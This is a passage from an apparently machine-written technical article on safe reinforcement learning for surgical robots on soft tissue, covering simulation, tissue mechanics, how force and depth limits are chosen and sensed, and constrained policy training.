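# Safe reinforcement learning for robotic surgery on soft tissue: writing safety constraints and verifying them

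## How surgical robots learn, and why soft tissue makes safety difficult

Safe reinforcement learning for robotic surgery is the study of surgical robots that learn a task by trial and error and keep within stated limits on what they may do to the patient. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and over many attempts comes to favour those that score well. Engineers call the limits constraints and keep them separate from the task score. Soft tissue means organs, vessels, fat, muscle and the membranes between them, as opposed to bone. It stretches, slides and tears, and a surgeon cannot operate without handling it.

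### From remote control to learned subtasks

Most robotic surgery today is remote control. The surgeon sits at a console, watches through an endoscope (a thin camera inside the body) and moves hand controls, and robotic arms reproduce the movements. *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes instruments that the surgeon moves by computer through one or more tiny incisions. Surgeons used one such machine, the da Vinci, in more than 3.1 million procedures in 2025, according to its manufacturer, Intuitive, in *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). The da Vinci performs no task by itself, and for that reason the FDA long avoided the word "robot". According to an agency text carried by FDAnews (2015), a robot by definition has a degree of autonomy, and the machines then on sale for minimally invasive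 surgery had none.

Researchers cannot reprogram a hospital da Vinci robot because its software is closed. They use the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version with open control software that lets a program command the arms in place of a surgeon's hands. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, calls the dVRK the standard benchmark platform and reports that more than 40 institutions have access to it. The dVRK's instruments are driven by cables that stretch and rub, so the tip can lag behind or overshoot the commanded position. Any safety limit in millimetres has to allow for that error.

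Researchers almost always automate subtasks, pieces of surgery with a clear start and end, rather than whole operations. In retraction, the robot grasps a flap of tissue and lifts it aside to expose what lies beneath. Cutting often takes two instruments, one to hold the tissue taut and one to cut, and the tension has to change as the cut lengthens. Suturing requires a long sequence of movements, which a single policy handles poorly. In SurgicAI, a simulated suturing platform that Shahid and colleagues describe, a system divided into smaller skills completed the whole task about half the time, compared with 15% or less for an undivided one. Other groups train robots to suck away blood, to keep the endoscope pointed at the surgeon's target, or to steer a guidewire, the thin flexible wire that leads a catheter through a blood vessel.

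The field grades the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 0 robot has no autonomy. A Level 1 robot, such as the da Vinci, assists under the surgeon's continuous control. A Level 2 robot carries out one preprogrammed task. The AquaBeam, for example, removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a plan that the surgeon has set. A Level 3 robot also generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews before the robot acts. A Level 4 robot performs procedures of several steps with partial human oversight, and a Level 5 robot performs a complete operation without a surgeon. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, placed 42 of 49 cleared devices at Level 1. Most research on soft tissue aims at Levels 2 and 3.

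The scale is inexact enough that sources can place the same task at different levels. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone to a patient-specific plan at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, an August 2026 article on the operating room, puts autonomous bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that an international technical report on medical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, replaces the single number with separate descriptions of who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. None of these schemes measures danger. A Level 2 action near an artery can do more harm than a Level 3 action on a hair follicle, and Lee and colleagues write that risk depends on the procedure. In bone milling and laser eye surgery, unlike soft-tissue surgery, the anatomy stays close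 enough to the plan for a programmed sequence to work once the surgeon has registered the bone or docked the eye.

### One retraction, step by step

Suppose a flap of fat covers the part of a kidney that the surgeon wants to reach, and the robot has to grasp its edge and fold it back. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the gripper's position, whether its jaws are closed, the flap's shape, and how firmly the flap adheres to the organ underneath. The program receives only part of this information, an *observation*, which may consist of joint angles and a camera image. An *action* is one small command, such as moving one millimetre to the left or closing the jaws. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns each observation into the next action. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the flap is in place or time runs out.

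After every action the program receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Once the gripper holds the flap, a simple choice is the negative of the distance between the held edge, at position x, and the place where it should end up:

r = −‖x − x_goal‖

The reward climbs towards zero as the flap nears its target. Training adjusts the policy π to make the expected total over an episode as large as possible:

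J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over many episodes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. At first, the policy acts almost at random. When an episode goes well, the training algorithm makes the actions in it more likely. After enough episodes, the robot lifts the flap reliably.

This reward does not account for injury. A hard yank earns more than a careful lift because it brings the edge to its target sooner. Among the known failures of surgical RL, Shahid and colleagues list jerky, high-force movements that satisfy a distance-based reward but damage the tissue. Distance is a proxy here, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the thing that matters.

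Imitation learning is the main alternative to RL. The program copies recorded demonstrations by surgeons and needs no reward. A policy that only imitates tends to fail in situations the recordings do not cover, whereas an RL policy can find movements that nobody demonstrated. The distinction matters when reading the surgical literature because one of its most striking results came from imitation learning. A system called SRT-H performed the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on eight specimens of pig tissue outside the body, all successfully and without human intervention. In their review, Shahid and colleagues warn against classifying SRT-H as RL, but they classify it that way elsewhere in the same review.

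### Why training happens in simulation

RL needs many episodes, and the robot performs badly in the early ones. On a living patient, a random action could perforate a vessel, and surgeons could not restore the tissue to its original state for the next attempt. In a simulator, torn tissue harms no one and the scene can be reset. Simulation is also fast. ORBIT-Surgical, a simulator for surgical robots, runs thousands of copies of a scene at once on a single graphics card, and Shahid and colleagues report that platforms of this kind have cut training from weeks to hours.

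Fast simulators gain speed by simplifying the physics. The finite element method, which divides tissue into small pieces and computes the stress and strain in each, is the most faithful approach but is too slow to run in thousands of copies. Fast simulators therefore mostly use position-based dynamics, which shifts the points of a mesh directly until they satisfy simple rules, such as neighbouring points staying a set distance apart. According to Shahid and colleagues, this reproduces the look of a retraction but cannot capture the non-linear mechanics of living tissue, its dependence on direction and blood supply, or bleeding. This is a problem for safety because the simulation may show the right shape but compute the wrong force, and injury is more closely related to force than to shape.

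Even the slower method, finite element simulation, does not fully match physical results. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* (Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a policy for tensioning and cutting in a finite element simulator. On the real robot, differences from the simulation sometimes led to entanglement and unintended deformation. Engineers call the difference between simulated and physical results the sim-to-real gap. In one retraction study, simulated and physical success rates differed by 50 percentage points.

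### What soft tissue does under load

Soft tissue stretches easily at first, while its wavy collagen fibres straighten, and then stiffens sharply once they are taut, unlike a steel spring, whose force rises in proportion to its stretch. One more millimetre of lift may add almost no force at the start of a retraction but tear the flap near the end. Limiting the gripper's travel therefore does little to prevent tearing unless the robot's controller has some measure of how much slack remains.

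Tissue is viscoelastic, which means that it behaves partly like a solid and partly like a thick liquid. It resists the same stretch more when the pull is fast, and if the gripper then holds still, the force gradually drops. The same force reading can therefore occur at the peak of a jerk or after a minute of steady tension, so a safe limit has to account for the rate and duration of the pull as well as its force.

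Tissue properties also vary between patients and within a single organ. Inflammation, scarring, age and earlier operations all alter how stiff a tissue is and how much it can bear. Simulators commonly leave out this variation. Shahid and colleagues list the assumption that anatomy is uniform and equally elastic in every direction as one of the field's persistent weaknesses. A policy can therefore perform perfectly on the average flap in simulation without being tested on a scarred one before it is used in the operating room.

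The endoscope shows the front of the flap but not the attachments behind it that hold it to the organ. Two flaps that look alike on camera can therefore respond differently to the same pull, with one lifting freely and the other tearing the surface it adheres to. In RL terms, the observation omits part of the state that safety depends on, and a better camera facing the same surface would not capture it.

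Organs also move while the robot works. Breathing pushes the liver and kidneys back and forth, so even a stationary instrument can press deeper into tissue as the tissue moves towards it. Leng and colleagues, whose work Renedo-Alonso and colleagues summarise, trained a policy to insert a flexible needle during this movement, which they modelled as a regular oscillation. This model describes quiet, ventilated breathing fairly well but is a poor description of a cough.

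The delay before harm appears is the hardest property of soft tissue to build into any training scheme. Tissue that a gripper has crushed may look intact and die later as its blood supply fails. A join between two ends of bowel may hold at the end of the operation and leak days afterwards. An episode in a simulator lasts seconds or minutes, so the reward never reflects this kind of harm. Measurements taken during surgery are a weak substitute. Shahid and colleagues cite a systematic review by Younes and colleagues, which found that the performance metrics used in robotic surgery rarely correlated with outcomes such as blood loss or leaks.

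### When contact is the task

Safety is easy to define for a robot that has to avoid a wall. The robot is safe while its distance d from the wall satisfies d > 0. Any contact is a failure, so the robot's position alone determines whether it is safe.

A robot cannot make retraction safe by avoiding contact, because the gripper must touch the tissue to lift it. The safe region lies between too little force and too much, and the upper limit depends on the tissue, the speed of the pull and how long it lasts. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for robotics in general. It defines a task as contact-rich when success requires dynamic, sustained contact in which motion and force depend on each other, and it excludes obstacle avoidance because a robot can complete it without touching anything.

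A purely geometric rule fails because motion and force depend on each other. If a controller commands a position slightly inside a surface, the resulting force depends on the surface's stiffness, so the same command can be harmless in one place and damaging in another. The equations of motion also change abruptly as the instrument goes from moving freely to touching, sticking and sliding, and a safety proof that relies on one smooth function may fail at these transitions. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe safe contact using limits on the force's size, rate of change and accumulated effect over time. Most of their examples are industrial, such as grinding and fitting a peg into a hole. Manufacturers can find out how much force their parts tolerate by testing a batch to destruction, but surgeons have no such figure for the particular piece of liver in the gripper.

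Some surgical hazards can be treated as obstacles, such as an artery near the diseased tissue a robot is cutting. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) lists excessive force, unintended contact and instruments leaving their permitted workspace as safety concerns. Geometric constraints can express the last two fairly well, but judging whether force is excessive requires knowledge of the tissue. A robot can satisfy both geometric constraints and still tear the flap of tissue it is supposed to hold.

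### How much work there is

The review by Shahid and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives the broadest count of studies. The reviewers searched for papers that combined surgical robotics with RL or imitation learning and at least one further theme, such as autonomy, sim-to-real transfer or deformable tissue manipulation. They found 1,497 records, removed duplicates to leave 849, and screened titles and abstracts to reach 522. They excluded another 262 before full assessment, including 87 whose text they could not obtain. They read the remaining 260 in full and kept 220. To qualify, a study had to contribute something new to the learning method and test it on a physical surgical robot or in a simulator with deformable tissue.

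The reviewers estimate that fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety-constrained methods, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a stated property) or evaluation in line with regulation. None of these studies reported a robot carrying out an RL policy autonomously on a living human. The reviewers also estimate that 65–70% of the work was done entirely in simulation and that 3–5% was tested on living animals.

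The 3% is a judgement, since nobody tallied the studies one by one, and it sits uneasily with other figures in the same review. One table puts safe and constrained RL at about 5–10% of the literature. Another, which goes through the safeguards individually, gives these estimates:

| Safeguard | What it does | Estimated share of studies | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force or torque threshold | Stops the robot when force passes a set value | 20–25% | None |
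| Detection of abnormal movement | Overrides joint motion outside the normal range | 15–20% | None |
| Uncertainty estimation | Signals a partial override when the policy's confidence is low | 10–15% | None, only a probability |
| Visual monitoring | Flags images unlike those in training | 5–8% | Partial |
| Control barrier function | Alters actions that would take the robot out of a defined safe region | 3–5% | Yes |
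| Lyapunov-based shielding | Uses a mathematical test of stability to restrict actions | 2–3% | Yes |
| Formal verification | Bounds the probability of unsafe configurations | Under 3% | Yes, probabilistic |

Control barrier functions alone, at 3–5%, would exceed the headline figure. The ordering, with simple cut-offs several times as common as methods with a guarantee, is more believable than the numbers.

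The review's design gives further reasons for caution. The reviewers did not publicly register their plan before the search began. They report that an internal protocol fixed the rules in advance, but an outsider cannot check whether the rules changed once results came in. The abstract gives a window up to March 2026, but the searches ran between January and May 2025, and the reviewers added a few early-2026 papers by hand. Preprints counted only if they dated from before May 2024 and had at least 50 citations, which works against topics that are recent in this field, such as safety constraints. The main search string also contained no term for safety, constraints or verification. The number of included studies is unclear, because the review uses 220 for that number in one passage and for the number of references, including guidelines and regulations, in another, while the reference list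 has 236 entries. The surgical experiments behind the percentages probably number well under 220.

Correcting for these flaws could raise the share of safety-constrained work from 3% to perhaps 10%, still a small minority. New papers on safety constraints continue to appear. The framework in *SSP* (March 2026) combines limits on a surgical policy's behaviour with limits on where the instruments may go. In tests, it kept positive safety margins without a significant loss of task performance.

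## Turning tissue injury into a limit the robot can check

A limit that a robot can check is an inequality between a measured quantity and a number. To turn "do not tear the flap" into such a limit, an engineer has to choose the injury to prevent, the physical quantity that predicts it, a way to sense that quantity during the operation, and the number at which the robot should stop. A poor choice at any step can leave the patient at risk even when the robot stays within its limit.

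### Which injury, and what predicts it

Perforation, a hole through the wall of a vessel or hollow organ, depends on the stress under the instrument's tip (the force divided by the area that bears it), and a peak lasting a fraction of a second is enough to cause it. Tearing depends on stretch at the weakest point of the tissue, which may be a hidden attachment several centimetres from the gripper. Crushing happens between the gripper's jaws and depends on the pressure and its duration. Bleeding depends heavily on location, because a pull that leaves fat unharmed can tear a small vein off a larger one. Loss of blood supply can result from fairly gentle pressure or traction if it holds the small vessels shut for long enough.

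The same kind of contact can cause different injuries at different forces. Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels*, note that hard contact with an artery can constrict it, thicken its lining over the following months, or split the layers of its wall and so cause a stroke downstream. A limit set at the force of perforation would not prevent injuries that plausibly occur at lower forces.

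No surgical robot measures the stress inside a vessel wall or counts dying cells, so the limit has to use a proxy, as the distance-based reward did, and often a chain of them. For example, motor current is used to estimate the force at the tip, that force is used to estimate the stress in the wall, and that stress is used to predict perforation. Each step is valid only under certain conditions, such as a known tip shape or known friction in the cables.

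### The families of constraint

The table lists the main ways to write a limit. In the formulas, p is the position of the instrument's tip, v is its velocity, and F is the contact force.

| Constraint | Formula | What the robot has to sense | An injury it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace box | a ≤ p ≤ b on each axis | Tip position | Perforation of an organ inside the box |
| No-go zone Z | distance(p, Z) ≥ d_min | Tip position and a current map of Z | Tearing of the flap in the gripper |
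| Contact force | ‖F‖ ≤ F_max | Force at the tip | Tissue death under a light, lasting pull |
| Pressure | F/A ≤ P_max | Force and contact area A | Tearing at an attachment far from the contact |
| Stretch | L/L₀ ≤ λ_max | Present length L and resting length L₀ | Tearing of scarred tissue that bears less stretch |
| Indentation depth | x ≤ x_max | Tip position and the surface's position before contact | Perforation where the tissue is unusually stiff |
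| Speed | ‖v‖ ≤ v_max | Joint motion | Slow perforation |
| Image proxy | g(image) ≤ g_max | Camera image | Any injury outside the camera's view |

Workspace boxes and no-go zones are the easiest limits to enforce because every robot arm measures its own joints, but the map of the anatomy is their weak point. If the tip may be up to 2 mm from where the joint sensors place it, and the artery up to 3 mm from where the scan placed it, then a clearance of 1 mm requires a zone that extends 6 mm beyond the mapped vessel. The robot then cannot reach a tumour 4 mm from that vessel. The artery also moves with breathing, so the engineer has to widen the zone further or update it continuously.

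A limit on contact force covers perforation more directly. Zhang and colleagues describe force limits that change with the region or the phase of the task, so that a fragile surface gets a lower limit. However, when a gripper's two jaws squeeze a piece of bowel equally from both sides, the forces cancel, and a sensor on the instrument's shaft registers almost nothing. A limit on crushing therefore needs a separate measurement of grip.

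Pressure is closer to the cause of many injuries than force is, but calculating it requires the contact area, which is hard to measure. Tissue wraps around an instrument as it presses in, so the area grows with depth, and a tilted jaw may touch with only one corner. To measure stretch, a camera can follow marks on the tissue and measure its current length L, but its length at rest, L₀, is harder to measure because tissue inside the body is often already under tension when the robot first views it.

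Speed limits help because tissue is viscoelastic. A simple model adds a damping term to the spring force, F = kx + cv, where x is the depth of indentation, v its speed, k the stiffness and c the damping, so limiting speed limits the damping term. Robertshaw and colleagues limit their simulated guidewire to 40 mm per second, and *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (2026) records the mean and maximum speed of a guidewire's tip alongside its contact force. Limiting or measuring speed does not rule out a guidewire slowly pushing through the vessel wall.

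Image proxies need no extra hardware. The function g might measure how pale the tissue has become, since pressure drives blood out of it, or how far its visible surface has shifted. A rule for robotic colonoscopy can use image brightness. But the image also depends on the lamp, the lens and any blood or smoke in front of the camera, all of which can change even if the tissue does not.

### When a displacement limit is a force limit

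Suppose that an engineer has settled on 1 N as the most a piece of tissue should bear, but the instrument has no force sensor. The usual substitute is depth. For small indentations, tissue behaves roughly like a spring:

F = kx

A limit on how far the robot presses into tissue limits the force only if the tissue's stiffness is known. Suppose the intended maximum force is 1 N. In tissue with a stiffness k of 200 N/m, that force corresponds to a depth of x = 1/200 m, or 5 mm, so the engineer programs a depth limit of 5 mm. If the robot then presses 5 mm into a patch with a stiffness of 500 N/m, perhaps scarred from an earlier operation, it stays within the depth limit but applies 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 N, which is 2.5 times the intended maximum.

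One fix is to set the depth limit for the stiffest tissue. With k at 500 N/m, the limit becomes 2 mm, which keeps the force at 1 N or less everywhere. In the soft patch, however, 2 mm produces only 0.4 N, which may be too little to hold the organ aside and give the surgeon the exposure the task was meant to provide. Camera errors also matter more, because misplacing the surface by 1 mm adds 0.5 N to the force on the stiff patch.

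The robot could instead estimate stiffness as it goes, by pressing slightly and dividing the change in force by the change in depth. That requires a force sensor, and a robot with a force sensor can limit force directly. The estimate also goes out of date as the tissue stretches and stiffens, so a stiffness measured over the first 2 mm underestimates the force at 5 mm.

### Each moment, a running total, or a probability

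The same quantity can go into limits of quite different strength. The strictest applies at every time step t:

F_t ≤ F_max for all t

A hard constraint is a limit the robot must never exceed. It suits perforation, which a single moment of excessive force can cause. But it doesn't limit how long the robot applies force, so a robot with a 1 N limit may hold tissue at 0.9 N for an hour.

A running total accounts for how long a force is applied. If Δt is the length of a time step, the sum of F_t Δt is the impulse, in newton-seconds, and the engineer sets a budget for it. However, this budget can allow a brief force strong enough to cause injury. A pull of 0.5 N for 10 seconds uses 5 N·s, while a jab of 5 N for 0.1 seconds uses only 0.5 N·s. A budget of 5 N·s allows both, although the jab is more likely to perforate the tissue. Preventing crushing and loss of blood supply requires a limit on the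 total, while preventing perforation requires a limit at each moment, so a robot that retracts bowel needs both. In RL, the budget usually applies to the average total over many episodes, which is a weaker constraint because the average can stay within budget even when a few episodes far exceed it.

A limit can also take the form of a probability:

P(F_t ≤ F_max for all t) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted chance of a breach. Zhang and colleagues mention such limits as a way to reduce rare but damaging spikes of force. How strict the limit is depends on whether δ applies to one step or to the whole episode. If the chance of a breach is 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one breach over 200 independent steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

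Scores based on the share of time spent within a limit are weaker than any of these. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) scores guidewire navigation in a simulated aorta by the percentage of time steps on which the force stays within 2 N, a threshold informed by Kundrat and colleagues' experiments. A 1,000-step run that scores 99% exceeds the threshold on ten steps, and its score is the same whether the force on those steps was 2.1 N or 20 N.

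### Where the force limits come from

Research on catheter robots sometimes gives 1.5 N as the force at which a human blood vessel ruptures, a number that traces back to measurements on rabbits. In *Detection of needle puncture to blood vessel using puncture force measurement*, Saito and Togawa (2005) were trying to build a machine that takes blood samples, and they recorded the force on a needle as it entered rabbits' ear veins. Ten of 14 attempts succeeded, and each of those ten recordings contained a characteristic peak that they thought might mark the needle piercing the vein wall.

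Jackson, Crinnion and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative verification of control methodology for robotic interventional neuroradiology procedures*, took from that work a puncture force of 0.15 N for a needle 0.4 mm wide. From it they derived two force limits for guidewires and catheters in a simulation of the arteries that lead to the brain. They divided it by a safety factor of ten to get 0.015 N, a desirable maximum that they considered probably too cautious. They also multiplied it by ten to get 1.5 N, which they treated as an absolute requirement. The multiplication relies on their estimate that a human artery is ten times harder to puncture than a rabbit's vein, which no measurement supports.

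The two limits, 0.015 N and 1.5 N, differ by a factor of 100. In the simulated navigations, an average of 62 to 69 points on the vessel wall received more than 0.015 N, depending on the controller, and no point received 1.5 N. All the controllers therefore fail under the lower limit and pass under the higher one. Robertshaw and colleagues later cited 1.5 N as a rupture threshold, although the force penalty in their training begins at 0.85 N. That is a little above the highest force a robotics engineer produced while steering the simulated devices from a keyboard.

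The group has since changed its limit to 0.70 N, which Jackson, Fischer and colleagues (2026) use in *Manual, Joystick, or Haptic Control*. The figure comes from an experiment in which Pavicic and colleagues pushed needles and cannulas (blunt-ended tubes) into the facial arteries of cadavers until they broke through. Aesthetic Medicine's *Study investigates whether different-sized cannulas are safer than needles*, a trade report on that experiment, gives average forces of 0.70 N for a 27-gauge needle, 1.12 N for a thicker 20-gauge needle, 0.78 N for a 27-gauge cannula and 1.50 N for a 22-gauge cannula. The same dataset could therefore have supported the old limit or the new one, depending on which instrument the group thought was most like a guidewire.

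Jackson and colleagues call 0.70 N highly conservative because guidewires and catheters are much more flexible than a needle. This is reasonable, since a flexible wire with room to bend will usually buckle before it can push as hard as a needle. But 0.70 N is an average with a standard deviation of 0.29 N, so about half the punctures took less force if the values spread evenly around it. Two standard deviations below the average is 0.12 N, only slightly more than the highest wall force in the 2026 experiment, which was just under 0.105 N. The typical readings were far lower, so the experiment is still reassuring, but the margin at the extremes is much smaller than a comparison with 0.70 N suggests. Arteries inside the skull also have thinner walls than arteries of similar width elsewhere, such as the facial arteries.

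A protective limit should start from the weakest tissue the robot may meet, but published figures often describe something else. *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (2024), which describes a robot that stitches vessels together, reports that pushing a suture needle through a pig's artery took at most 0.80 N in 16 tests. That maximum is useful for making sure the needle goes through every time, but a limit meant to prevent punctures should be based on the minimum force.

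Force limits in robotic ultrasound are much larger. *Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, by Duan, Yang and colleagues, caps the force of a probe on a model of a human back at 10 N and gives no source for the figure. The model's mean stiffness is 195 N/m, so by F = kx the probe would sink 51 mm at the cap. Images of the spine became clearer as the force rose from 0.5 to 5 N, which makes 10 N a generous limit for imaging, whatever its relation to injury.

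Other groups use 20 N, though for different reasons. *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (2023), a review, puts the acceptable force below about 20 N, depending on the tissue, and notes that under 1.2 N the probe may not be in full contact with the skin. *Design and Evaluation of a Compliant Quasi Direct Drive End-effector* (2024) extrapolates from clinical data to link 20 N to discomfort or pain. *Deep Kernel and Image Quality Estimators for Optimizing Robotic Ultrasound Controller* (2023) uses a 20 N limit to protect the phantoms, which are gel models used in place of patients.

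A more defensible method starts from what the task needs. *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization* (2026) defines the target force as the smallest one that gives nearly the best image:

F* = min{F : Q(F) ≥ Q_max − δ_Q}

Q is the average image quality at force F, and δ_Q is a tolerance for noise. The formula keeps the robot from pressing harder than the image requires, but it cannot prove that F* is harmless. A separate supervisor blocks any command that would raise the force above 4.5 N and withdraws the probe if the force reaches 5 N.

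### Why the numbers do not transfer

The clearest reason that one force limit cannot suit every instrument is that instruments differ in shape. A force of 1.5 N on a flat wire tip 0.4 mm across produces a pressure of about 12 N per square millimetre. A force of 10 N on an ultrasound probe with a 6 by 1 cm face produces about 0.017 N per square millimetre, roughly 700 times less. A limit in newtons that suits the probe would not protect tissue from the wire.

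Penetration force varies even among instruments of the same nominal size. *The Use of a 27-Gauge Cannula in Aesthetic Medicine* (Siperstein, 2022) reports a range of 0.8 to 2.2 N across brands of 25-gauge cannula, depending on taper, flexibility and coating. Siperstein injects facial fillers and was defending a preferred cannula, but the range comes from another group's laboratory comparison. A hospital that changes supplier could therefore invalidate a force limit even if the robot's software stays the same.

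The figure also depends on the specimens. Pavicic and colleagues used four cadavers with an average age of 74.5, and Siperstein points out that the force needed to enter an artery fell with age. The cadavers had been frozen fresh, which avoids the brittleness caused by chemical preservation, but their arteries had no pulse or blood pressure. If the figure is applied to a patient of 40, or to one of 90 with calcified arteries, both the size and the direction of the error are unknown.

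Data from needle punctures of arteries can't set the limits for bowel and liver, because these organs are injured in different ways. A gripper is more likely to crush the bowel wall or cut off its blood supply than to pierce it. To find a useful limit, researchers would need to clamp living bowel at a known pressure for a known time, release it, and later examine the tissue under a microscope. The result would be a curve of pressure against duration rather than a single force. Liver is softer, bleeds from its whole cut surface, and can tear where a ligament pulls on its capsule, so it would need its own curve and a separate limit on traction.

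### Measuring force at the tip

*Robotics in neurointerventional surgery*, a review of robots for treating vessels in the head and neck, lists three ways to obtain the force on a catheter: a sensor in its tip, a sensor in the part of the robot that drives it, and an estimate from images or a mechanical model. The tip is physically the best place for a sensor but the least practical, because the sensor has to fit in a few millimetres or less, survive sterilisation and keep working in blood.

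A sensor outside the body is easier to build, but it measures a sum. For a catheter,

F_base = F_tip + F_friction + F_drag

where friction acts along the vessel wall and drag comes from the blood. In a winding artery, friction can be the largest term, so a rise at the base may mean that the tip has caught on the wall or merely that the catheter has entered another bend. Instruments for keyhole surgery have the same problem at the port, where the abdominal wall pushes on the shaft.

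Without any force sensor, a robot can estimate force from its motors. The torques τ in the joints and the force F at the tip are related through a matrix J, the Jacobian, which describes how joint movements move the tip:

τ_measured − τ_free = Jᵀ F

τ_free is the torque the arm would need to make the same movement without touching anything, including the torque needed to overcome its own weight and friction. Any error in τ_free produces a false force reading. With a 10 cm lever arm, an error of 0.05 N·m appears as 0.5 N at the tip, half of the 1 N limit in the stiffness example. τ_free is hard to predict on the cable-driven dVRK because friction changes with the direction of movement and with wear.

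Direct sensors have errors too. In their 2026 experiment, Jackson and colleagues placed eight thin pressure-sensitive films on a printed model of a patient's arteries to measure how hard the guidewire and catheter pressed on the wall. The uncertainty at each site was 0.028 N at 95% confidence, and repeated readings at 0.1 N varied by about 15%. Average peak forces were 0.003 N for manual navigation and 0.007 N for the robotic controllers, both much smaller than the uncertainty. The films can show that forces at those eight sites stayed far below 0.70 N, but they are too imprecise to rank the controllers and would have missed any peak between them.

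The robot also needs time to stop. If F_tol is the force that the tissue tolerates, e the sensor's error, v the speed of approach and T the delay between a reading and a halt, the robot should react at

F_stop = F_tol − e − kvT

With a tolerance of 1 N, an error of 0.1 N, a stiffness of 500 N/m, a speed of 10 mm per second and a delay of 50 milliseconds, the force rises by 0.25 N during the delay, so the robot has to react at 0.65 N. At twice the speed, it has to react at 0.4 N. Speed limits and force limits therefore depend on each other, and an engineer who sets them separately may find that neither holds.

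A springy mount reduces the overshoot because it lowers k, which in this formula is the combined stiffness of the tissue and the robot. The compliant probe holder in *Design and Evaluation of a Compliant Quasi Direct Drive End-effector* reached a peak force of 13.94 N during sudden movements, compared with 28.57 N for the robot arm. However, a mount that gives way under load also lets the tip drift, which reduces precision.

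### Force-sensing instruments in 2026

Intuitive's da Vinci 5 surgical robot, which the FDA cleared in 2024, is available with optional instruments that measure the forces their tips exert on tissue and let the surgeon feel them. According to Intuitive, the sensors read push, pull and directional forces about 1,000 times a second. The company does not list grip force among these measurements. It says an on-screen dial called Force Gauge displays relative force from 0 to 6.5 N. That range is not based on tissue injury, so a reading of 3 N does not indicate whether the tissue in the jaws can bear that force.

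The instruments became more widely available in 2026. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records a clearance on 11 March for a new version. In May, Intuitive raised the permitted number of uses from six to 15 for most of the range, so each sensor now has to stay accurate through more rounds of cleaning and sterilisation. Intuitive (2026) announced European approval on 8 September. But for heart operations such as mitral valve repair, the US clearance covers only instruments without force feedback, according to Intuitive's *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures*.

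There is little evidence that the sensors prevent injury. In 2024 Intuitive reported up to 43% less force on tissue in preclinical trials and said that this "may translate to less trauma". The 43% is the best case, and force is only a proxy for injury. Intuitive also cites a 2025 pilot study by Chang and colleagues of patients' outcomes after colorectal surgery, but a pilot study is too small to establish how often a rare injury occurs. In May 2026 the company said it was still investing to generate evidence of better outcomes.

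The da Vinci's software is closed, so a research group cannot feed readings from its commercial sensors into a learned controller without the manufacturer's help. Force at the instrument also differs from tension in the tissue, which also depends on how the other instruments and the body's own attachments hold the tissue. ICT&health's *Intuitive brengt nieuwe functies da Vinci 5 naar Europa* reports that the University of Twente and Radboudumc, a Dutch teaching hospital, are studying whether AI can learn to estimate that tension during an operation, as experienced surgeons now do largely by feel.

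### How a proxy fails

A proxy can fail because conditions change, as when tissue stiffens under a fixed depth limit, or because it covers only part of the event. In the 2026 experiment by Jackson and colleagues, all four ways of steering passed the force test and counted as safe. Yet joystick steering averaged 1.56 slips per navigation, in which the guidewire or catheter came back out of a vessel it had entered, compared with 0.13 under manual control. The force threshold did not detect these slips, which are losses of control near a vessel wall, though not injuries themselves.

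Training can teach a policy to injure tissue in ways the proxy misses, a danger that is smaller with a human operator. If a movement injures tissue without raising the proxy, nothing in the training discourages it, and if it is also quick, the reward favours it. For example, a retraction policy with a force limit at the gripper could learn to brace the instrument's shaft against the liver and lever the flap upwards. This keeps the gripper force low but presses on an organ that no sensor covers. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people, or in this case an algorithm, optimise against it.

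Combining several constraints leaves fewer such gaps. A no-go zone around the liver that applies to the whole shaft, a limit on force at each moment and a limit on cumulative force would together rule out the levering movement and most long, hard pulls. To find the injuries these limits still miss, an engineer has to run the trained robot on tissue specimens, because a simulator that does not model injury cannot show them. A pathologist examines the specimens without seeing the force readings, and the engineer counts how many of the injured specimens came from runs that stayed within every limit.

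## Training a policy under constraints

Once an engineer has written a limit as an inequality, the training algorithm has to produce a policy that satisfies it. Most algorithms start by turning the limit into a *cost* c_t, a number that the simulator records with the reward after every action. For a force limit of 1 N, c_t can be 1 on each step where the force exceeds 1 N and 0 otherwise. If a quick pull in the retraction task earns 0.6 more reward per episode than a careful one but exceeds the limit on one step, training on the reward alone leads to the quick pull.

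### A penalty in the reward

The simplest remedy subtracts the cost from the reward:

r′_t = r_t − βc_t

The engineer chooses the weight β before training. With β = 0.5, the quick pull still scores 0.1 higher than the careful pull. With β = 0.7, it scores 0.1 lower, so the policy learns the careful pull. Penalties are so common because nothing else in the algorithm has to change. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) used a penalty to train tissue retraction, and Robertshaw and colleagues penalised the force on a guidewire.

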